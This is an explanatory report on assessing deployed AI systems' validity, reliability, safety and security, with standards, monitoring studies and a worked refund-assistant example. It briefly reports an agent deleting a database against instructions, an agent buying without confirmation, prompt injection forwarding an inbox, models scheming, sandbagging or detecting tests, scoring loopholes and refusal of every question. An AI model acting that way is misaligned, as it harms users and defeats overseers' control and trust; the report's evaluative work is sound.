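# Assessing the validity, reliability, safety and security of AI systems after deployment

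## What validity, reliability, safety and security mean

An AI system is deployed when people begin to use it for real work, such as answering a bank's customers or sorting a hospital's scans. Whoever is responsible for the system then needs to know whether it does its intended job (validity), keeps doing it (reliability), avoids putting anyone in danger (safety) and withstands deliberate abuse (security). These are properties of the whole deployed system, which includes the model, its data sources, tools, settings, users and surroundings, so a system can lack all four even if its model has excellent test scores.

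Regulators ask much the same questions. Examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, review the defined purpose and permitted use of a bank's AI, testing and performance monitoring, and cybersecurity (OCC, 2026).

### The definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023. The chapter on *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes most of its definitions from international standards, mainly ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a short vocabulary from two bodies that write worldwide technical standards. NIST is revising the framework and had not published a new version by early December 2026. According to the notice on the online edition, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the White House has told the agency to remove references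 to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The definitions of validity, reliability, safety and security mention none of these, so they will probably survive, but the framework's pages on fairness are more likely to change.

ISO/IEC define trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". A system that behaves well is not trustworthy in this sense unless someone can show that it does.

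ISO/IEC leave validity out of their list of characteristics, and NIST defines validation, the activity, rather than validity, the property. In NIST's definition, which comes from the quality-management standard ISO 9000, to validate a system is to confirm with objective evidence that it meets the requirements for a "specific intended use or application". A valid system, then, is one that meets those requirements. Because the use is specific, a chatbot can be valid only for a particular purpose, such as telling a given bank's customers about their fees. Measurement validity is a separate concept that concerns whether a measurement supports the conclusion somebody draws from it.

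Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The time may be measured in calendar days, operating cycles or distance driven, as long as the unit is stated. ISO/IEC also use a looser definition from cybersecurity, "consistent intended behaviour and results".

A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not bring about a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. A system can fail this test without injuring anyone, as when a driverless car speeds through a closed lane with road workers in it and misses them all. A safety claim covers only the conditions that somebody has written down.

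The two documents define security differently. NIST calls a system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. This means that secrets stay secret, nobody tampers with the data or the model, and authorised users can reach the service when they need it. ISO/IEC define security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to harm or damage a system. Read strictly, this might exclude the theft of a customer database by someone who copies it and damages nothing, so NIST's definition is more useful. ISO/IEC's mention of intent is still worth keeping because security, unlike the other three properties, involves someone looking for weaknesses. A claim that a system is secure therefore means little unless it specifies the attacker. NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks (2026) classifies them partly by the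 attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Accuracy, robustness and resilience are closely related to these properties and easily confused. Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values, or to values accepted as true. NIST wants every accuracy figure to come with a realistic test set that represents expected use, and with details of the method. Without these, the figure describes little more than performance on the test set. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance under varied circumstances. NIST extends this to unanticipated settings, where a robust system should at least keep potential harm to people small. Accuracy and robustness both contribute to validity, but NIST warns that they can conflict. Resilience is the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, and to degrade gracefully when necessary. For example, a customer service assistant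 is robust if it still answers correctly when customers misspell their questions, and resilient if, when its database fails, it tells customers, passes them to a human and recovers within minutes.

NIST's list of characteristics also includes accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness with harmful bias managed.

### Verification and validation

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes two ways a service can fail. Either it does not comply with its specification, or the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Verification checks the system against the specification, while validation, as the paper uses the term, checks the specification itself. This is close to the ISO idea of validation as confirming that a system serves its intended use.

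Suppose a bank requires its assistant to answer within three seconds and to take every answer from the published fee schedule. Testers verify the system by confirming that it does both. But most customers turn out to ask about disputed payments, which the fee schedule does not cover, so the assistant meets its specification without doing its job. This gap tends to be wide with AI systems, because a bank can specify a response time but can hardly specify the right answer to every question a customer might ask. Assessing these systems therefore depends more on validation, which requires evidence of how people actually use them.

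### How the properties come apart

Suppose the fee schedule is a year out of date, so the assistant always quotes the old fee. Its answers are consistent but wrong, yet if the written requirement was to quote the schedule, it performs as required. Whether to call it reliable depends on whether "as required" refers to the written specification or to the customer's need, and it is wise to settle this before reporting a reliability figure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by acting through software tools. On its measure of consistency, an agent that fails a task on every attempt gets the same top score as one that always succeeds.

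A system can also be reliable by any ordinary standard yet unsafe. Rabanser and colleagues recall that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. An agent may finish hundreds of jobs properly before a failure like this, and its failure rate alone would not distinguish it from an agent whose rare failures are badly formatted tables.

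Safety is easy to achieve if a system has no other requirements. A medical assistant that declines every question gives no dangerous advice, although its refusal may still endanger someone who has nobody else to ask. Avižienis and colleagues name availability and safety as conflicting attributes that designers must trade off, and the refusing assistant is an extreme case of that trade-off.

Finally, an accurate system can still have very poor security. An e-mail assistant might sort 99 of 100 ordinary messages correctly and still forward the whole inbox to a stranger when an incoming message contains instructions to do so (an attack called prompt injection). Ordinary mail contains no such instructions, so a score on ordinary mail is no evidence of whether the assistant would follow them.

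### The disagreement over how they relate

NIST's diagram shows validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, and NIST calls them a necessary condition of trustworthiness. This is hard to dispute, since nobody should rely on a system that does not do its job. But a system can be safe or secure without being valid. An assistant that refuses every request can be safe, and NIST itself mentions "inaccurate but secure" systems as an undesirable possibility. The diagram works better as advice on the order of work during development, when there is little point in expensive attack testing of a product that will not stay in use. Once a system is live, its operator cannot wait until validity is settled before addressing safety.

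Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as part of reliability. They found that engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control think of reliability along four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They include safety because these industries always consider how severe failures are as well as how often they happen. The US aviation regulator, for instance, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" only to mean a bound on how severe failures are, and they leave out attacks.

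They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of two numbers, the probability that a task breaks a constraint and the average severity of the breaches on a scale up to 1. An agent that commits the worst possible breach in one task out of a hundred therefore scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, which would look close to perfect when averaged with the other dimensions. So they treat any decline in safety separately, as a hard constraint. Their disagreement with NIST is therefore smaller than it first appears, because they classify safety as part of reliability but assess it separately.

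In the older tradition of dependability engineering, Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". They add a practical criterion, that the system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Reliability (continuity of correct service) and safety (absence of catastrophic consequences for users and environment) are attributes of dependability, along with availability, integrity and maintainability. The 1992 book from which their paper grew also made security an attribute, but by 2004 the group regarded it as a composite of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which overlaps with dependability but does not fall wholly inside it.

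This scheme is attractive because it measures everything in failures, by their frequency and severity, whether the cause was a design mistake, a worn part or an intruder, so an operator can keep a single log. Avižienis and colleagues also insist on interpreting all the attributes in a relative, probabilistic sense, because faults are unavoidable and no system is ever totally reliable, safe or secure.

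Engineers still use the scheme. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (2026), a review of work on virtual replicas of physical systems, organizes its subject by the dependability attributes. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) objects that these attributes describe systems in isolation and against static specifications, whereas trust between people and machines grows out of sustained interaction. The objection about isolation seems unfair, because Avižienis and colleagues allow a system to include its human operators and users, and they want its requirements stated for a given use environment. The objection about static specifications is stronger, because a specification written at launch may no longer describe the job when users and surroundings change.

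Which scheme is right matters little to someone assessing a system, as long as they judge validity, reliability, safety and security separately. Combining the four judgements into one score requires deciding how much danger a given gain in usefulness is worth. NIST says that analysis can expose such a trade-off but cannot resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake in the particular setting.

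### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Developers now commonly evaluate AI systems before release, and the results are valuable, but they leave the four questions open, partly because outputs vary. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that an AI system may behave differently, sometimes very differently, on the same input. If an assistant gives a harmful answer to a certain question one time in a hundred, a tester who asks it twenty times has about an 82 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 20) of seeing no harmful answer.

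Real use also differs from the controlled settings of most pre-release evaluations, and no test team can reproduce all the ways in which people, tools and other software will interact with a system. Rabanser and colleagues give two examples besides the deleted database: OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Internal assessments had found these systems capable. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

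Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives now and the data its makers used to build or test it. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly brighter images, a program trained on the old scanner's images may begin to miss tumours, even though the program itself has not changed. A shift in the inputs does not always affect performance, so it is a reason to reassess the system but does not prove that the system is failing.

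There are several kinds of shift. To find out whether one has harmed performance, an operator needs correct answers to compare with the system's outputs. In live use, these reference labels are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" (Dolin and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues). The hospital may learn only a year later which patients had the disease.

### What NIST found about monitoring

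NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published NIST AI 800-4, a study by Rao and colleagues, in March 2026. The study covers the monitoring of AI systems after release, and uses "monitoring" to mean any kind of measurement. The centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants from industry, research and elsewhere. The team also reviewed literature, starting from 23 papers and ending with 87. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks into categories, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. Three language models helped with the first draft of the categories. The study describes what practitioners and researchers worry about. It does not measure how well anyone monitors AI systems, and the number of remarks under each heading depends on who attended and which papers the team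 chose.

The main finding is that people across the field agree monitoring is needed, but best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are still "nascent". One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Another asked whether anyone had established performance baselines to compare later results against. In monitoring whether a system still works as intended, participants were troubled more by the lack of good methods than by deciding what to monitor, while the reverse was true for legal compliance.

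This evidence ends in June 2025, and tools have surely improved since. The gap has not closed, however. In the November bulletin on NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a meeting of more than 400 people in May 2026, the agency still lists monitoring and evidence collection under future work. The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies have to write in place of "artificial intelligence" under an order of 29 September 2026. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

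Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. Most of these correspond to one of the four properties, although Rao and colleagues did not design them that way.

| Monitoring category | What the operator watches | Nearest property |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Validity, and reliability over time |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure keeps up a consistent level of service | Reliability, and availability as a part of security |
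| Human factors | How people and the system interact; quality and transparency of outputs | Validity, in part |
| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Security |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | None in particular |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including effects on human flourishing | Safety, very broadly understood |

Safety has no category of its own. The codebook's sample remarks for security include two questions that many would call questions of safety: whether a model has a high propensity for scheming (pursuing aims of its own while hiding them), and whether it subverts monitoring by sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). This placement can be defended because ISO/IEC's definition of security refers to intentional, unauthorised acts and does not require an outsider, although applying it here means attributing intentions to a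 model. Side effects on the wider world go under large-scale impacts.

The six categories have no obvious place for an ordinary accident, such as an assistant telling one patient to take the wrong dose, with no attacker, no scheming and no effect on society at large. Functionality monitoring might well give that error the same weight as a misspelt name. Rao and colleagues do discuss incident reporting as a method that cuts across all six categories, and they admit that the categories overlap. One participant touched on severity when discussing human factors, saying that it "changes the stakes" whether the users are children or doctors. But an operator who uses the six categories as a checklist will have to add a line for danger, recording how bad each failure was as well as how often failures occurred.

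## Turning a property into a claim that can be checked

Nobody can refute the claim "the system is reliable", because it is compatible with any number of errors. A refutable claim needs a definition of what counts as a failure and how severe it is, the operating conditions, the exposure (the number of opportunities to fail), a comparison, a threshold, a confidence level and an expiry date for the evidence.

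In an invented example, a retailer uses an AI assistant to decide 20,000 refund requests a week. The assistant reads the customer's message, any photographs and the order record, then grants or refuses the refund. At release, reviewers checked 2,000 of its decisions and found 80 (4 per cent) wrong. The retailer wants to claim that no more than 6 per cent of decisions are wrong in any month.

### The parts of a claim

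The retailer first needs to define "wrong". It might call a decision wrong if it differs from the one trained reviewers reach when they apply the written refund policy to the same material. Reviewers will sometimes disagree, so the retailer also needs a rule for those cases, such as asking a third reviewer.

Good definitions leave little to judgement. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has long counted "disengagements", which occur when the safety driver of a self-driving test car takes control because of a technical failure or some other concern. This leaves room for judgement because drivers may differ in what concerns them. In February 2026 the department proposed counting, among other things, hard braking, defined as a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a public road with a limit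 of 35 miles per hour or more. Two people applying this definition to the same data from the car would get the same count.

The retailer should record the severity of each error separately, since an error might cost a customer $2 in delivery fees or $900 for a broken refrigerator. It should note the amount and who lost it, and write a separate claim for failures that could hurt someone.

The operating conditions might be that requests are in English and come from US customers, the current refund policy applies, and the order database is working. If the retailer leaves these conditions out of the claim, it can later dismiss a bad month as exceptional, for example because of the Christmas rush.

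The assistant makes about 87,000 decisions a month, so an error rate of 6 per cent would mean about 5,200 wrong decisions. The denominator of the error rate should include only requests that the assistant decided itself. If it starts passing difficult requests to staff, its error rate will fall even though it is doing less of the job, so the retailer should also report the share of requests the assistant passes on.

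The retailer's baseline of 4 per cent comes from a sample, and the true rate at release was probably between 3.2 and 5 per cent. If the threshold were also 4 per cent, an unchanged assistant could easily exceed it by chance in about half of all months. A threshold of 6 per cent would avoid this but allow about 1,700 more wrong decisions a month than the baseline. The retailer has to decide whether that is acceptable, preferably before it sees any results. If it wanted to claim instead that the assistant does better than the staff who used to do this work, reviewers would also have to score staff decisions on similar requests.

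A confidence level is necessary because reviewers see only some of the decisions. ExecutiveGov describes a NIST publication that distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The retailer knows the system's exact accuracy on the 2,000 checked decisions but has to estimate its accuracy across the wider population of similar decisions.

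Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random decisions each month. If the true error rate were 6 per cent, they would find 47 or fewer errors less than one time in twenty, so a result that low supports the claim with 95 per cent confidence. By the same reasoning, 74 or more errors refute it. Anything in between is inconclusive, and an assistant that still errs 4 per cent of the time would produce an inconclusive result about one month in nine. The retailer should decide in advance what it will do in those months, because if it keeps checking decisions until the result is favourable, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

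Finally, the evidence needs an expiry date. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a possible international standard, notes that evaluation results generally hold only for a limited time. This is especially true of AI systems, because their environment can change and some systems keep learning.

### Three claims about the refund assistant

The full reliability claim might read:

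> In each calendar month, no more than 6 per cent of the assistant's decisions on customer requests are wrong. The claim covers requests from US customers, in English, under the current refund policy and with the order database working. At release, 4 per cent of 2,000 decisions were wrong. A decision is wrong if trained reviewers reach a different one from the same material. Reviewers check 1,000 random decisions a month and record the cost of each error. With 95 per cent confidence, 47 or fewer errors support the claim and 74 or more refute it. The result expires after a month, or as soon as the retailer changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the policy.

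A refund assistant may seem to have little to do with safety, but some customers want their money back because a product has burned them. If about 50 requests a week report something of this kind, a safety claim could be:

> When a customer reports an injury, a fire or an overheating product, the assistant alerts a trained person within an hour in at least 99 per cent of cases. Reviewers search all requests for such reports and expect to find about 650 a quarter. At 95 per cent confidence, 2 or fewer failures support the claim and 12 or more refute it. The result expires after three months, or after any of the changes listed above.

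The reviewers have to search for themselves. If they relied on the assistant's list of dangerous products, they would miss the reports it failed to recognise.

The security claim has to specify an attacker:

> An outsider with an ordinary customer account and no help from staff cannot obtain more than the price paid for an order or read another customer's data, whatever text they write or files they attach. Two testers with the same access try for five working days each quarter, and one success refutes the claim. The result expires after three months, or after any of the changes listed above.

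The claim includes no tolerated error rate, because an attacker who finds one trick that works can repeat it. It also has no confidence level, because five days without a success show only that these two testers failed, and a more patient attacker might succeed.

### Whether the evidence fits the claim

A precise claim also needs measurement validity, which means the evidence has to support the conclusion. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to lose validity by comparing systems using data collected for monitoring or for a regulator. Its case study is automated driving, where two public sources of US data are easy to misuse in this way.

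California has required companies testing self-driving cars to file disengagement reports every year since 2014. The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), they are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They leave out private roads, other states, simulation and all driving under a deployment permit, so they don't show how a company's cars perform once in regular service.

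The other source is a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Since 2021, the order has required named companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on during the crash or at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

Lin and colleagues distinguish four mismatches between such data and a comparative claim. The first is a construct mismatch, in which the data measure something other than what is claimed. Disengagements show how often drivers took over, which is only loosely related to how safely the car would have driven. A company that tells its drivers to step in early will record more disengagements and may well run safer tests. Tests of AI agents have a similar problem, since a model may find a loophole that earns points without doing the task. NIST therefore wants tasks and scoring to capture what the evaluator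 meant to measure.

A mismatch of exposure arises when a count has no suitable denominator, such as miles driven. Suppose company A reports 40 crashes over 10 million miles and company B reports 15 over 1 million. B has fewer crashes but a higher rate, at 15 per million miles compared with A's 4. The federal data do not allow this correction because, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far these travel.

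Even with the mileage, A might have driven mainly on quiet suburban roads and B in a city centre, which is a mismatch of domain. Lin and colleagues regard the conditions of use as part of the claim, so A's crash rate would support a claim about suburban driving.

The last mismatch concerns how events get into the data. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* notes that Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post. Crashes can also be overcounted, because several reports may describe the same one. An older NHTSA summary concluded that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric".

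NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will have to report about 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions, and 3,704 involving driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human. These figures don't show which type of system is safer, because crashes are reported differently for each. Companies must report many minor crashes involving automated systems but only serious ones involving driver assistance. Driver assistance is also installed in millions of privately owned cars, whose makers may never hear of a crash.

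IIHS, the US insurance industry's road-safety institute, has asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to collect mileage under the order, which it describes as an early-warning mechanism and not a programme for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. NHTSA can still request mileage during an investigation. Its decision seems reasonable for finding defects, since one alarming crash can justify an investigation however many miles a system has driven, but it leaves the public unable to rank the systems.

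Mileage data can be obtained, however. MITRE (2025) pooled them from several manufacturers to study driver assistance and got results consistent with earlier research. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules, which California adopted on 28 April 2026. According to Automotive Fleet, the rules require data on miles travelled, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking.

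### The evaluation contract

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. The evaluator starts from the decision that the evaluation must support, then asks what evidence would be enough. The contract has five requirements because it separates governance (who controls and interprets the data) from capture.

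| Mismatch | What the contract requires | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Define the capability and an outcome that represents it | Count decisions that reviewers judge wrong; complaints would miss most refunds granted in error |
| Exposure | Specify the opportunities for failure | Count the requests that the assistant decided that month |
| Domain | Define the conditions of use and the scope of the claim | Do not use a January full of Christmas returns as evidence about June |
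| Capture | Document how observations arise, who classifies them and how analysts get them | Keep messages and photographs until reviewers have seen them |
| Governance | Specify data access, comparison, transparency and independence | Choose reviewers who do not report to the team that runs the assistant |

Governance is the hardest of these because the operator usually has both the best data and the strongest interest in the result. Lin and colleagues point to a study of 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles, which could adjust for exposure because Waymo supplied the mileage. Rigorous evaluation would often be impossible without operators, so they would let operators take part but ask for open methods, outside audits and independent replication where feasible.

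Lin and colleagues propose the contract but have not tried it on a live system. It does not explicitly require a threshold, a confidence level or an expiry date. A retailer could therefore satisfy all five rows and still claim only that its assistant "performs well", which no evidence could refute. The contract is most useful for checking a claim that already includes a threshold, a confidence level and an expiry date.

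### NIST's draft framework

NIST has proposed a similar order of work. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft, AI 200-2, on 7 August 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A "TEVV-Athlon" is an assessment that an organisation designs for itself, in which "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure.

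Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages:

1. Articulate and organize. The organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. The retailer might want to know whether the assistant can go on deciding refunds without a human check.
2. Define and construct. It decides what to measure and how, which for the retailer includes the definition of a wrong decision and the monthly sample.
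3. Apply and measure. It runs the assessment and collects the data.
4. Synthesize and interrogate. It interprets the results so that they can inform a decision, and asks what they leave uncertain.

The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a consultant on technology risk, welcomes this because organisations can easily come to value a completed checklist more than the information it was meant to provide. The draft also warns of Goodhart's law, by which a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. If the refund team's bonuses depended on staying under 6 per cent, for example, doubtful decisions might start to count as correct. But without a standard list, an organisation can choose easy objectives and meet them, so a reader of the results has to examine the objectives too.

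Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026, and no final version had appeared by early December. The final version may have "SI" in its title and a new number, since NIST has moved its latest draft on attacks to a different series. The separate proposal for an international standard on testing was still an outline at the end of July, according to NIST.

### Why most of the evidence is statistical

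Engineers can sometimes use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. Such a proof would make the monthly sample unnecessary. However, NIST's outline states that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable" and that evaluations will often reveal tendencies or likelihoods instead.

Theory limits what can be checked. Under Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies the theorem to AI agents, and one of its examples is "This agent stays within its refund limit". Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI to show that no guardrails are robust against all adversarial prompts. NIST (2026) presents a proof of this kind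 as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously.

Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs. Somebody may still prove that a particular program keeps to its limit. For a large model, the more immediate obstacle is size. A model that reads 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can receive about 10^940 different inputs. Verification tools can reason about whole sets of inputs at once, but a large model's inputs rarely divide into sets on which its behaviour is simple enough for this.

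Even with unlimited computing power, someone would still have to write the specification, and NIST's outline notes that some requirements cannot be made precise enough to verify. The refund policy might promise money back for goods that "arrive damaged". A reviewer can usually judge such a case by looking at it, but a proof would need a formula for which photographs show damage and whether the customer caused it, and nobody has one.

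### Where proof is possible

Some parts of the deployed system are much simpler than the model. Suppose the assistant can only propose refunds, and a short conventional program, the payment gate, pays them. Let P be the price paid for an order, R the total refunded on it so far, and a the amount of the proposed refund, which must be positive. The gate pays only if R + a ≤ P. At first R is 0, so it does not exceed P. Each payment raises R to R + a, which the gate has already checked is at most P. So R never exceeds P, whatever the model proposes and however an attacker words the request.

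This proves the part of the security claim about money, provided that every refund passes through the gate, the order records are correct, and the gate handles requests for the same order one at a time. Without the last condition, two simultaneous refunds could each pass the check. Engineers can inspect or test each of these assumptions far more easily than they can inspect a language model.

The choice of rule also matters. *Intent-Driven Computing* argues that guardrails around individual calls do not cover combinations of calls. For instance, a limit of $200 per refund would allow three $150 refunds on a $150 order. The gate prevents this by checking the running total. It also acts before the money leaves, whereas runtime monitors, as the same paper notes, observe effects when the damage may already be done.

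A gate does not need to approve everything that is safe, so the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) is not an objection to all such gates. If a gate sends a legitimate goodwill payment above the purchase price to a human, the retailer loses some convenience but keeps the guarantee.

There is therefore a strong case for building such components wherever a limit is easy to write down and breaking it would do serious harm, as with payments, access to customer records or the deletion of data. The gate does not help the retailer check the reliability claim, which still requires sampling decisions.

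## Collecting evidence from a system in use

To check a refund decision months later, reviewers need the material that the assistant had at the time. If the order record has since changed, or nobody knows which version of the model was running, they may be able to tell that the decision was wrong but not why. The retailer usually can't recreate this material afterwards, so it has to decide what to keep before it knows what will go wrong.

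### What to log

| What to record | For the refund assistant | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Model, instructions, settings and refund policy in force | Errors from before and after an update end up in one rate |
| Input | Message, photographs and order record as they stood then | Reviewers judge the decision on facts the assistant did not have |
| Output | The decision, the amount and the text sent to the customer | Nobody can tell a wrong decision from a badly worded one |
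| Tool calls | Each database query and its result | A failed lookup looks like bad judgement |
| Human overrides | Who changed a decision, when and why | Corrections by staff make the assistant look better than it is |
| Outcome | Payment made, item returned, later complaint | Reviewers' opinion is the only evidence of error |

ISO/IEC (2025) list similar contents, including user overrides, in a draft standard on logging for AI systems. They concede that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running, so the retailer should expect to revise its list. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached its final draft by June 2026 but was still unfinished. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act will require automatic logs from high-risk systems, from December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

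Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose assistant recommends a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The investigators need to know which model, prompt and settings were live in the customer's channel that day, who approved them, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many companies this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and e-mail threads.

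Under a stricter test in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer must be able to reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including its inputs, retrieved context, tool calls, output and any human intervention. None of the studies of trading agents that the paper reviewed recorded everything needed to do this.

Ren and colleagues treat an assistant's explanation of its own decision as a claim to test, because a model's stated reasons can differ from whatever produced its output. They prefer records that the agent cannot change. In their invented example, the agent's books show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. The retailer can likewise compare its assistant's record of refunds with its bank's record of refunds paid.

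Rerunning a decision is not a safe substitute for a complete log of it. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which leading models were only 50 to 96 per cent repeatable on identical inputs. A rerun may give a different answer because of chance, a changed model or a changed input, and only a complete log can narrow down the cause.

Even a log with all six items can miss how people used the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight, which system-level logs don't capture. If an employee approves 300 proposed refunds in ten minutes, the log shows 300 human approvals. The retailer should also record how long each approval took and what was on the screen.

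### Who can see what

No single organisation holds all of this evidence. The model's developer knows when it changed the model and may see the text the retailer sends to the model, but it does not learn whether a refund was right. The retailer has the orders, overrides and complaints, but may not hear about changes to a model it rents. The payment company sees only the transactions. Perhaps only the customer knows whether the refrigerator arrived broken.

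Rao and colleagues found complaints throughout the literature and their workshops that developers often do not know how customers use their models unless those customers monitor the use and report back. Contracts or privacy law may forbid sharing activity logs. Employers have no record of some use, such as when staff ask an AI service work questions through a personal account.

Ojewale and colleagues propose shared identifiers, so that each organisation can keep its own records and still match them to the others' during an investigation. This seems more realistic than keeping one common log. The retailer could start by putting the same request number on the model call, the refund and the complaint, and by contractually requiring the supplier to announce model changes.

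### Privacy

A log detailed enough to reconstruct decisions will also contain private information such as home addresses, and perhaps a photograph of an injury. Removing names gives only limited protection. Rao and colleagues cite the warning that timestamps and details of activity can identify a user even when the attached identifier reveals nothing. Deleting records early conflicts with the need to wait for outcomes and with retention rules. Ren and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires operators to keep high-risk systems' logs for at least six months.

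Aggregated analysis partly solves this problem. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, uses language models to summarise conversations and sort them into groups, so that analysts read descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. The retailer can learn from these descriptions that 2 per cent of requests concern overheating products, which it may not have expected.

Aggregated results lose detail. The Clio paper describes this as a trade-off between privacy and granularity, and warns that the tool cannot definitively establish what a user intended. A description of a group of conversations will not show whether the assistant alerted a trained person within an hour in each case. If the analysis leaves out very small groups to protect the people in them, it will also miss a failure that has affected only four customers. Aggregates are good for learning what people use a system for, but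 to measure errors the retailer still needs full records of a random sample. It can keep these records under restricted access and delete them once reviewers have finished.

### Why correct answers are scarce

A log records what the assistant did but not the reference labels needed to score it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes how operators without such labels watch for changes in a system's inputs and outputs instead.

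Some labels arrive late. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and may have replaced the model by then. Others take too much staff time to collect for every case. If a reviewer needs six minutes to check a refund decision, checking 1,000 a month takes 100 hours, while checking all 87,000 would take more than 50 full-time staff.

Labels are hardest to get when outcomes can be observed only for the cases a system approves. Suppose a bank's lending system approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default. The bank knows that 5 per cent of its approvals were mistakes, but not how many of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid. The system could have made anywhere from 35 errors, if none of them would have repaid, to 335, if all of them would have. The bank's records would be the same in either case, and waiting longer would not show how many errors the system made.

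The bank could lend to 30 of the 300 applicants it refused, chosen at random. If 12 repay, about 40 per cent of the refusals were probably mistakes, though with so few loans the true figure could easily be 25 or 60 per cent. The bank would lose money on the 18 defaults and some borrowers would be left with debts they cannot pay, so this method suits small loans better than mortgages. The problem is milder for refunds because reviewers can look at the same photographs whether the assistant granted or refused the refund. Sometimes acting on a prediction changes the outcome itself, and choosing a different sample cannot correct for that.

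### Which cases to check

Random sampling gives every decision the same chance of review, so the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. However, a random sample contains few rare events. About 50 of the retailer's 20,000 weekly requests report an injury or a dangerous product, so a random sample of 400 would contain one of them on average.

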